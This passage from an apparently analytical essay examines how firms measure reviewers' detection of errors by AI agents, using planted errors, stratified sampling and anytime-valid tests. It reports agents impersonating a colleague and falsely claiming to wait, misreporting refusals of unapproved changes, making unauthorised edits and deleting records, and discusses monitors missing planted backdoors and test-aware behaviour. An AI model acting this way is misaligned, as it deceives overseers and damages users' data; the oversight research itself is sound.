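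*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used part of this design on an AI reviewer. The experimenter set the error rate, told the reviewer what it was, and put at most one wrong figure into each short financial brief. The software counted how many lines of the companies' accounts the reviewer looked up. The same measure would work for people. If the system recorded whether a clerk opened the order and the returns policy, the firm could tell the errors she never looked for from those she looked at but didn't recognise.

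Such an experiment would take a lot of reviewing time because rare errors are hard to collect. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40% with reasonable certainty would require each group to see about 390 errors. At 1% prevalence, that means 39,000 cases per group, or 1,300 hours of reviewing at two minutes each, which is more than three months' work for the retailer's whole team. At 20% prevalence, it takes 65 hours. The numbers needed would be somewhat higher in practice because errors seen by the same person aren't fully independent. A company that already employs hundreds of reviewers could run the test within their normal work by varying the mix of cases in each person's queue.

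If the result shows that load matters most, the retailer should give each clerk fewer cases. If time matters most, it should limit how many cases she handles in an hour. If rarity matters most, confidence-based routing has an advantage that the earlier calculations left out. In a queue of 400 doubtful refunds with 50 errors, errors make up 12.5% of cases instead of 1%, and in the 2005 experiment an increase of about that size roughly halved the share of targets that people missed.

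## Planting known errors to measure and sustain reviewers' attention

A firm with too few real errors to test its reviewers can plant some. It slips cases it knows to be wrong into the clerks' usual queue and counts how many they catch. This measures the detection rate, *c*, of the firm's own staff on its own files. Supporters also hope that planting errors keeps reviewers alert, since people who expect to find errors may look harder. The evidence that planting errors measures detection is much better than the evidence that it keeps reviewers alert.

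The idea is older than airport screening, where it is now most common. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and factory inspectors.

### What goes into the queue

At the retailer, a manager might copy an old refund, change the customer's name and move the purchase date back so that it falls outside the returns window. The case appears in a clerk's queue like any other. If she approves it, the payment system blocks the refund because the case number is on a hidden list. The firm must also exclude the case from its error statistics, from the clean run that a stepped taper depends on, and from the data used to train the confidence score.

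Airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rate as 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she looks at the bag again without it, so that a planted gun can't distract her from a real one. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. A message also appears when a screener misses a planted item, according to *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

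Instant feedback helps reviewers learn, but it also reveals which cases were planted. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has only seen projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it projected nothing. The retailer could wait until the end of the shift to tell its clerks which refunds were planted. They would learn less from each mistake, but until then they would have to treat every suspicious refund as real.

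Under European Union rules, screeners whose scores for detecting planted items fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Some airports also reward or penalise staff according to these scores.

Penalizing individual reviewers fairly takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for rough comparisons and recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job. On average, a screener had to see 125 projected items in half a year to reach 0.7 and 214 to reach 0.8. By the last half-year, more than four-fifths of the screeners had seen too few for 0.8. If the retailer planted five errors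 a day and split them between two clerks, each clerk would need 86 working days to see 214, so the retailer could judge the team long before it could fairly judge either clerk.

### From planted errors to missed ones

Suppose that the retailer plants 50 wrong refunds among 4,000 reviews over ten working days, and the clerks catch 20. Their detection rate is 40%, but with only 50 planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. In the same ten days, the clerks also catch 12 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the number of real errors in the files they read was about

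12 / 0.40 = 30,

so 18 slipped through. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging some and seeing what share of the next catch has tags.

Allowing only for uncertainty in the detection rate, the number of real errors is between 22 and 45. Luck also affects how many real errors the clerks caught, and allowing for both widens the range to roughly 17 to 52. This estimate is imprecise, but without the planted errors the manager would know only about the 12 real errors the clerks caught.

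The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If they aren't, it can be badly wrong:

| Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Real errors present | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 18 |
| 40% | 20% | 60 | 48 |
| 40% | 10% | 120 | 108 |

The clerks' results are the same in every row (20 planted errors and 12 real ones), so the manager can't tell from them which row describes her situation.

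The estimate can also be wrong when each planted error resembles a real one but the mix of types differs from the mix among real errors. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 25 wrong amounts and 25 late returns, and the clerks caught 18 of the wrong amounts but only two of the late returns. If the 12 real errors they caught were nine wrong amounts and three late returns, the separate estimates are 9 / 0.72 = 12.5 and 3 / 0.08 = 37.5. That makes about 50 real errors, of which the clerks missed 38, more than twice the 18 missed errors that the combined calculation gave. The estimate for late returns is very rough because it depends on two catches, but the manager can still see that the clerks need help spotting them.

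In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) considers a similar correction for AI systems that review scientific papers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of the 11 systems caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. He suggests that if the systems usually catch only a tenth of some kind of error, real papers may contain ten times as many as the systems find. This correction doesn't work for errors that no system catches. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information from a paper. If the retailer's clerks never notice a missing fraud check, the firm can't estimate how many refunds lack one, though planting such refunds would show that the clerks miss them.

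Realistic errors are hard to make. Litvak discarded his first batch because the AI systems found the errors too easily, and he doesn't know how closely the final set resembles the mistakes in real papers. The retailer could reuse old errors, but those its clerks caught last year are likely to be the easy ones. It should include some that clerks approved and that were discovered only through a complaint or an audit.

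The firm also has to count the good refunds that clerks reject. Buser and colleagues couldn't count wrongly rejected bags because the airport's system recorded only total rejections, many of which were for ordinary breaches such as oversized bottles.

### Planted threats and real ones

Buser and colleagues compared how well screeners detected projected threats and real prohibited items. Over four years, 728 screeners at one European airport responded to almost 1.2 million projected threats, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests that the researchers analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation between the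 two in one dataset and none in another.

However, the screeners scored higher on projected threats than on real items. Their average score on projected threats reached about 90% in the later part of the study, which would suggest that they miss one threat in ten, but they missed about one in five in the tests with real items.

The projected images may be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the machine projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected one onto a bag.

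Scores on projected threats also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at their job or had learned the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every threat, and replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

Their study can't show whether planting raises the detection of real threats, because it had no comparison group of screeners who never saw projected ones. Indirect evidence suggests it could. Planting makes targets more common, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that changing how often threats appeared in a simulated screening task changed how readily screeners reported one. Screeners who report threats more readily should catch more real threats as well as planted ones, but also raise more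 false alarms. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that brief practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting targets when targets became rare again. But if planted cases have some recognisable feature, reviewers may get better at noticing that feature without getting better at finding real errors.

Even if planting improves attention, a team with fixed hours gains little from it. The retailer would have to replace 36 real refunds with planted errors to raise the share of wrong cases in a random daily queue of 400 from 1% to 10%. In the 2005 experiment, the same increase cut the miss rate from 30% to 16%. At those rates, the clerks would catch about 3.1 real errors a day instead of 2.8. If planting did not improve their attention to real errors, they would catch about 2.5. Measuring the detection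 rate takes only five planted errors a day, so it is much easier to justify.

### Laboratories that test themselves

Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Firms that hire people to moderate posts or label data do something similar when they mix in items that experts have already labelled.

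Reviewers can know that an item is a test without knowing the answer. In typical chemistry proficiency tests, staff know which samples are tests, according to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*. Some laboratories measure a test sample several times and report the average, though they would measure an ordinary sample once. Anecdotally, some also stop other work to concentrate on the test. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on samples disguised as ordinary work than on declared tests.

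That study is one reason the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, began disguising its tests in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the programme in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. The laboratory's quality staff invent a suspect and an offence, prepare evidence to match and submit it through the police property room. By 2018, they aimed to plant cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly work.

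Analysts had completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018, and the laboratory counted every result as satisfactory, though by a fairly lenient standard. One analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked the ticked box for fingerprint work. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases. Testing the whole process therefore found faults that a test of chemistry alone would have missed. Hundl and colleagues also cite an analysis in which blind testing cut error rates by as much as 46%, depending on bias and penalties, but they had no comparison group to confirm a reduction in Houston.

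### Doctors and AI reviewers

Doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it properly, epocrates reports. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

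More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, so the rarity of errors can't explain much of this. Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent a flawed draft without any edits. Another six or so typically changed something but left the error in, and a firm that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted them as attentive. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

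With only 20 doctors and four errors, the true detection rate could be well above or below this range. The result also comes from a simulation, in which no patient would receive the message.

Planted errors can also test AI reviewers, and the experimenter can control how much those reviewers check. In *Counting the Bandages*, a Claude model reviewed financial briefs that each contained one planted error. It caught none of the errors with no lookups in the companies' accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every figure in a brief. Each result comes from 25 briefs.

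The catch rate also depended on the kind of error. When allowed at least one lookup, the reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from the wrong company, which left a telltale duplicate in the brief. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds, such as swapped digits or a figure from an earlier period. The same reviewer would have scored much higher on a test made up mostly of copied figures.

The reviewer also checked less when the experimenter overstated the quality of the drafts. In one test, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but the instructions gave the figure as 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine wrong figures got through. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. A firm should therefore test an automated reviewer with the instructions and spending limit it has in daily use, because a test with unlimited lookups would reveal little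 about a reviewer whose limit allows only three.

The experimenter planned to compare planted errors with the drafting model's own mistakes, but the model made none in 140 briefs. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reviewer would catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones.

### Proposals for testing agent oversight

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, throughout their internal agents' work. The companies would then report an end-to-end miss rate, the share of planted flaws that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The researchers also want companies to plant flawed agent proposals for decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a new model, and report how many the decision-makers override.

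Apollo Research has already tested automated monitors this way, planting failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review would miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no published test of this kind on the human reviewers who come after the monitors. They also warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how often reviewers and monitors catch flaws in normal use, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

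An end-to-end miss rate includes the errors that reviewers never see, which a test of the reviewers alone leaves out. Suppose the retailer plants 100 wrong refunds among the cases its automated checker reads. The checker flags 60, the clerks have time to open 40 of those, and they catch 20. The clerks' miss rate is 50%, but the end-to-end miss rate is 80%.

A firm needs the figures for each stage to know what to fix. In this example, perfect clerks would still catch only 40 of the 100 errors, because the checker missed 40 and nobody read another 20 that were in the queue. The queue matters even more at Anthropic, where people read so few of the flagged transcripts that they would never see most planted flaws.

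### Spotted tests, lost time and tainted records

Houston's analysts recognised 51 of the 901 planted cases, including 31 of 284 in the section that tests seized drugs. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. Two analysts sitting near each other noticed that their drug samples were almost identical. One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a case was planted because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

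The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to any analyst who spots a test and can explain how, while a wrong guess costs the analyst a dollar. The quality staff use the explanations to disguise the tests better, but Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. At the retailer, such awareness might lead clerks to read each file more carefully, or to look only for customers with a suspiciously short order history. The firm should exclude any case that a clerk recognises as a test from its estimate, or the detection rate will look too high.

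Reviewing five planted refunds takes the retailer's clerks ten of their 800 minutes a day. Creating them takes longer, because the order, the messages and the agent's log all have to match. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run a programme like Houston's. A refund is easier to fake than a blood sample, and a firm could use software to generate most of the file, but someone still has to check that the case contains only the intended error.

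Planted cases can also leak into real records. The Houston laboratory uses an internal list to keep planted DNA profiles out of the national database, and it plants fingerprints only for crimes whose prints examiners search in a local database alone. The answer key can be wrong too. The quality staff once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. If a clerk rejects a supposedly good refund, the manager should check the file before she counts the rejection as a mistake.

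Staff may resent tests designed to catch their mistakes. Hundl and colleagues attribute much of their programme's success to the support of managers and analysts, who can cite their results when they testify in court. Refund clerks get no such benefit, and Mitchell and colleagues' worry about workplace surveillance applies here too. Reporting one rate for the whole team would make the tests less threatening, and the firm would lose little by it when it has too few planted errors to judge individuals.

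### A trial that counts real errors

To find out whether planting has a lasting benefit, a trial would have to count real errors. An experimenter could randomly assign clerks to three groups: one with no planted errors, one with planted errors and immediate feedback, and one with planted errors but no feedback until the trial ends. Experienced staff who didn't know which group each clerk was in would then reread the real cases and record which errors the clerks had caught and which good refunds they had rejected. These auditors would also miss some errors. *Counting the Bandages* notes that an audit that misses the same share of errors in every group makes a difference between the groups look smaller but can't create one.

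The trial should last at least six months, since a novelty effect could fade within weeks. In the final two months, the experimenter would stop planting errors for half of the clerks in each group that had been receiving them. If those clerks then missed more real errors than colleagues who still received planted ones, the firm would need to keep planting errors. If clerks improved only at catching planted errors, they would have learned to recognise the test.

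As in the experiment on rarity, time and load, each group would need to see about 390 real errors. A queue of doubtful refunds, where one in eight is wrong, would supply them in about 3,100 cases, far fewer than a random queue would need. Rereading those cases at ten minutes each would take roughly 520 staff hours per group. But errors are already common among doubtful cases, so planting more may improve attention less there than in a random sample. If a trial found no benefit in the doubtful queue, planting might still help where errors are rare.

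## What a reviewed sample can show and what it misses

Once a firm knows roughly what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can use their reviews to estimate the errors in the cases nobody opened. This evidence is often weaker than managers expect. Even if the retailer's clerks catch every error in the refunds they check, a day in which they find none could still include well over a hundred wrong refunds.

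### Four hundred clean reviews

Suppose the clerks review *n* randomly chosen refunds and find nothing wrong. If the agent gets a share *p* of refunds wrong and the clerks never miss an error, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which is close to 3/*n* for samples of more than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the retailer's 400 daily reviews the limit is 0.75%, or 150 wrong refunds a day out of 20,000. This is an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower. A single error among the 400 raises the limit to about 1.2%.

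Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess such trials, advises them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. The retailer's equivalent of that thoroughness is the detection rate, *c*. A review finds an error with probability *pc*, so the limit on *p* becomes 3/(*nc*).

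| Detection rate | Highest error rate after 400 clean reviews | Wrong refunds a day at that rate | Clean reviews needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 300 | 6,000 |
| 13.6% | 5.5% | 1,100 | 22,000 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, which is probably too low for clerks whose whole job is to review. Clerks that inattentive would need 55 days to complete 22,000 reviews. If the agent were wrong in 1% of cases, these clerks would still report no errors on 58% of days.

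### Errors before the first catch

Reviewers catch an error only if the case is in the sample, which has probability *s*, and they notice the mistake, which has probability *c*. On average, the first error they catch is therefore number 1/(*sc*). With a 2% sample and a detection rate of 13.6%, that is

1 / (0.02 × 0.136) ≈ 368.

Bad luck can make the wait much longer. There is a 5% chance that the agent makes about 1,100 errors before reviewers catch one.

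If a fixed team does *R* reviews a day and the agent handles *N* cases, *s* is *R*/*N*. The team catches *Rpc* errors a day on average, so the first catch takes 1/(*Rpc*) days, whatever the traffic. In that time the agent makes

*Np* / (*Rpc*) = *N* / (*Rc*)

errors, which grows in proportion to traffic. The table assumes 400 reviews a day, an agent that is wrong in 1% of cases and a detection rate of 13.6%.

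| Cases a day | Sampling rate | Average time to the first catch | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 1.8 days | 37 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 1.8 days | 368 |
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 1.8 days | 3,676 |

A manager who reads only the reviewers' results would see about one error every two days in all three rows, with no sign that the number of wrong refunds had grown a hundredfold. Traffic can outgrow staff quickly where agents do most of the work. By November 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

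The number of errors before the first catch, *N*/(*Rc*), does not depend on the agent's error rate, because a better agent makes errors more slowly but reviewers also take longer to catch one. If the agent is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the first catch takes 18 days, and the agent still makes 368 errors first. Better reviewing reduces that number. If the clerks caught half of the errors they saw, it would fall to about 100. Even if each review then took twice as long, so that the team did only 200 a day, it would be 200.

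### Dodge's plan with reviewers who miss errors

Missed errors also distort a stepped taper, because they count towards the clean run. Dodge's plan therefore responds to *pc* instead of *p*, and the share of cases it checks becomes

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *pc*)^*i*).

Reviewers correct a share *cF* of the errors, which leaves an error rate of *p*(1 − *cF*). For an agent that is wrong in 1% of cases, with a clean run of *i* = 100 and a sample of *f* = 10%, the results are:

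| Detection rate | Share of cases checked | Error rate the reviewers report | Error rate left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 1% | 0.77% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.92% |
| 13.6% | 11% | 0.14% | 0.985% |

In the last row, full checking lasts 107 cases on average, followed by more than 7,000 cases of sampling. The whole procedure removes only about 1.5% of the errors, but the small sample looks justified because the clerks report that the agent is right about 99.86% of the time.

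Dodge's limit on the errors left behind also fails when reviewers miss most errors. If an agent is wrong in 5% of cases, perfect reviewers following the plan leave only 0.25% of cases wrong. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors check 18% of cases under the plan and leave 4.9% wrong. Even if they checked every case, they would still leave 4.3% wrong.

A firm that plants errors can use the results to correct the reported error rate. It should also require a longer run of reviews that find no errors, since 735 such reviews by these clerks provide about as much evidence as 100 by perfect reviewers.

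### Errors in a few kinds of case

A random sample can hide a high error rate in a rare type of action, even when reviewers catch every error they see. Suppose that 100 of the retailer's 20,000 daily refunds go to gift cards. A 2% sample includes about two of them a day. After ten days without an error, the 4,000 reviews put an upper limit of 0.075% on the overall error rate. But only about 20 of those reviews covered gift-card refunds, so the agent could be getting 14% of gift-card refunds wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The limit for each subgroup then depends on how many people in it they studied.

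Two systems with the same overall error rate can also fail at very different rates in use. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies models that stand in for experiments when researchers search for a good design. In random audits, two of the models had error rates of 24.7% and 25.2%. In use, the first never failed and the second always did, because failure depended on whether the errors fell on the designs the search selected. Auditing the selected designs distinguished safe models from dangerous ones in every case tested, and required two experiments a round. At a refund desk, fraudsters can similarly concentrate claims where the agent makes errors, by repeating whatever story gets a refund approved.

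The usual remedy is a stratified sample, which sets a number of reviews for each kind of case. The retailer could take 30 of its 400 daily reviews from gift-card refunds. If reviewers found no errors in ten days, that would show that fewer than 1% of gift-card refunds are wrong, and the upper limit on the error rate for all other refunds would rise only from about 0.075% to 0.081%. One small group takes up few of the team's reviews, but 20 groups at 300 reviews each would take the whole team 15 days. The firm also has to think of the right groups beforehand.

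As with confidence-based routing, the firm must weight the results before it estimates the overall error rate. Each reviewed case counts as 1/π cases, where π is the case's chance of being sampled. A gift-card refund, with a 30% chance, therefore counts as about 3.3 refunds, and any other refund counts as about 54.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audits of whether researchers understand the work AI has done for them. It recommends choosing some audits at random or by organisational unit, even if others are chosen because of signs of risk. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but 459 are needed if only 1% would fail. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is false if one team has stopped reading what its agents produce.

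Reading one example of each kind of case isn't enough either, because an agent may handle the same task correctly one day and badly the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, 2,128 runs in all, and compared the database before and after each run. Each model caused damage on only a few tasks, from seven for the smallest model to one for the most capable, and no model caused damage in every run of the same task. In the main set of 13 damaging combinations of model and task, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. In a separate set of five, the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi considers that set too small to confirm the 80% figure.

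The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, in five of 32 runs. An auditor would need to review about 18 runs of that task to have a 95% chance of seeing any damage. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermittent damage, so the study can't show how common it is in ordinary work. But it does show that one correct refund is poor evidence that the next refund of the same kind will be correct.

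### Harm spread over many steps

A reviewer who sees one action at a time will miss some failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A reviewer who drew one of those turns at random would have seen only an agent waiting for a colleague to reply.

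Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run but became visible in the result only much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in nearly nine out of ten of those, no agent acted on it. This is a good reason to read whole sessions, including the early steps.

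The evidence has two weaknesses. A Claude model did the annotation, and no one has yet measured how well it agrees with human readers. The study also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often a reviewer would find similar contradictions in successful ones.

Reading whole sessions is slow. The agent looking for Alex Turner took 98 actions. At ten seconds an action, a reviewer would need about 16 minutes to read them, and the retailer's team could read only 49 such sessions a day. Reading so few sessions in full makes sense if most serious errors depend on how the steps connect, but not if most are wrong amounts that a clerk can spot in the final payment.

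Many small changes can add up to a large one. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent reassigned 189 customer-service cases that it should not have touched. The scoring system rated each reassignment as low severity and scored the run by the worst single one, so the whole run was rated low. Khurdi left the rating in place and acknowledged the flaw.

At the retailer, a customer might obtain 30 refunds of $40 in a month, each with a plausible story. Even a reviewer who reads complete files could miss the pattern, because a 2% sample has only a 12% chance of including two or more of the 30, and different clerks might read them. The firm could sample customers instead of refunds and have one clerk read each customer's whole history. At two minutes a refund, this customer's history would take an hour to read, so the firm would probably want software to total the refunds first.

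Reviewers of whole sessions also have to check what the agent changed, because its account may be false. In 12 of 16 runs of one of Khurdi's tasks, Llama 3.3 70B reported refusing a change that needed approval, but the database showed that it had made the change. A reviewer who read only the transcript would have recorded 12 correct refusals. Other models made unauthorised changes openly, so Khurdi doesn't treat false refusals as typical of agents. Comparing the database before and after a run catches both false refusals and open violations, but someone must first define which changes each task permits.

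### Errors that leave nothing in the file

A reviewer can't find a contradiction in a file if the relevant fact never entered it. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, examines this problem in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. State employees decide how much each household receives. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay for part of the benefits. Experienced staff can reduce errors by checking cases before the state pays, but they don't have time to check them all.

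Chohlas-Wood used federal data on 2024 payments to simulate three ways of choosing which cases staff check. In the first, an AI system reads every file and sends staff only the possible mistakes it flags. In the second, staff search the cases that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error. In the third, staff check the AI's flags and then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest. Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia started with error rates of 6% or more.

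| What staff review | Jurisdictions that can get below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Only the AI's flags | 19 |
| Whole cases in order of risk | 25 |
| The AI's flags, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 |

The AI could flag a wage that a caseworker had copied incorrectly from a payslip, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of useful flags before the state reached the target, so extra time for checking flags wouldn't have helped. The state had to review unflagged cases to reach it. The AI was still valuable, because in the median jurisdiction where both methods reached the target, searching by risk alone cost about seven times as much as using the flags first.

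No real AI system took part, so these results depend on assumed performance. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are right, and that staff who check a correct flag fix the error 80% of the time. A search without a flag takes ten minutes per part of the case, twice as long as checking a flag, and succeeds half the time. Changing which errors the AI can detect moves the flags-only result from 14 jurisdictions to all 27. The public data also give most states a lower starting error rate than the official figures, which makes the target easier to reach.

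The assumption about searches matters most for omissions. The simulation gives staff the same 50% chance of correcting undisclosed income as of correcting a copying mistake. A risk score may show that a household's figures look unusual, but it doesn't show that someone has a second job. If staff seldom discover such a job in ten minutes with the file, the simulation overstates the benefit of reviewing unflagged cases. Chohlas-Wood tests higher success rates for these searches but not lower ones.

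The federal data come from a much more thorough review. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors interview the recipients again and collect new information. The retailer could do the same on a small scale by having a clerk phone the customer, check the delivery company's records and confirm the returned item is in the warehouse. At 20 minutes each, ten audits a day would replace 100 ordinary reviews. If the audits found no errors in 60 days, the retailer could say that fewer than 0.5% of refunds contained an error that this type of audit would find.

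### Damage done before review

Reviewing cases after the agent has acted also lets errors build up while the cases wait in the queue. If the clerks are two days behind, an agent that is wrong in 1% of cases makes another 400 errors before they review the first one. Some of the harm may be permanent. On one of Khurdi's tasks, a model damaged records in 12 of 16 runs, and in nine of those it deleted records that its tools couldn't restore. Khurdi concludes that every run needs a check at the moment the agent commits a change.

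A firm can gain some of that protection without reading every case. The retailer could hold each day's refunds overnight, review 400 of them and release the rest only if the sample looks normal. If clerks catch half of the errors they see, they would find about two on a typical day. If a fault pushed the error rate to 5%, they would find about ten, and the firm could stop 1,000 wrong refunds before paying any of them. However, all 20,000 customers would have to wait until the next day, and the check would still usually miss a fault that affects only gift cards.

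Complaints can come from any case, including those that nobody reviewed. Suppose half of the 200 daily errors leave the customer with too little, and a fifth of those customers complain. The firm then learns of 20 errors a day, ten times as many as the clerks catch in the sample. But customers who received too much have no reason to complain. The firm might therefore review more of the refunds that the agent granted and fewer of those it refused.

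A firm can't calculate an error rate from complaints unless it knows what share of affected customers complain, and for Cigna's denials that share may have been anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. Complaints also arrive late, and someone has to work out which ones are justified and link them to the original cases. Reversals, such as a payment that a manager later cancels, have the same problems because somebody must notice the error first.

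### When the error rate changes

Chohlas-Wood notes that SNAP's payment error rates rose substantially nationwide just after the pandemic. The retailer's error rates could also rise substantially after a new returns policy or a change of model.

Dodge had a rule for choosing a sample large enough to detect a sudden jump. As Hryniewicz explains, he limited the chance that inspectors would find nothing in the next *N* items after the error rate jumped to an unacceptable level, *p*_r. With fallible reviewers, the condition is

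(1 − *fcp*_r)^*N* ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable chance of finding nothing. Suppose that a kind of refund almost never goes wrong, and the retailer wants a 95% chance of catching an error within 20,000 cases of a jump to 1%. Perfect reviewers need a sample of 1.5%. Reviewers who catch half of the errors need 3%, and those who catch 13.6% need 11%, or about 2,200 reviews.

If errors already occur regularly, finding one doesn't show that anything has changed, so the firm has to watch for a rise in the number it finds. Suppose the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and clerks catch half of the errors in 400 daily reviews. They would go from catching an average of two errors a day to four, but even before the change they would catch four or more on about one day in seven. Over five days, the expected total rises from 10 to 20. An alarm set at 16 catches would detect the change 84% of the time,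 with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal five-day period. The agent would make 1,000 extra errors during those five days. If clerks caught only 13.6% of the errors in their reviews, the same test would take 18 days, and the agent would make almost 3,700 extra errors.

Complaints can reveal some changes much sooner. If a fault raised them from 20 a day to 40, a manager could be fairly sure after one day that something had changed.

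### Checking the results every day

The rule of three assumes that the firm chose its sample before it saw the results. Managers usually look at the results every day, and they may cut review after a good day. Suppose that the true error rate is 0.75% and the clerks judge every action correctly. A day of 400 reviews has a 5% chance of showing no errors, but a manager who waits for such a day has a 64% chance of getting one within 20 days. She would then be wrong to claim 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.75%.

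Statisticians have developed tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results, and these tests can be understood as bets. The retailer opens an imaginary account with $1 to test whether its error rate is at least 0.75%. One suitable bet increases the balance by about 0.38% after each correct refund and halves it after each wrong one. If the error rate really is 0.75% or more, the account doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The manager can therefore check the balance every hour and conclude that the rate is below 0.75% as soon as it reaches $20. With perfect reviewers, this takes 794 clean reviews, or about two days instead of one day. Each error the clerks find adds about 184 clean reviews to that total.

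Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine this kind of test with risk-weighted sampling. Their method, AAELI, makes bets against many possible values of the rate at once and keeps those that the bets haven't ruled out. Language models first judge every case, and the software uses their judgements and earlier human labels to predict what a person would decide. A simplified version of the score for each case is

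*m* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *m*),

where *m* is the prediction, *Y* is the human verdict, π is the chance of review, and *R* is 1 if a person reviews the case and 0 if not. The second part corrects the prediction, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Every case must keep some minimum chance of review, since no weight can make up for a kind of case that people never see.

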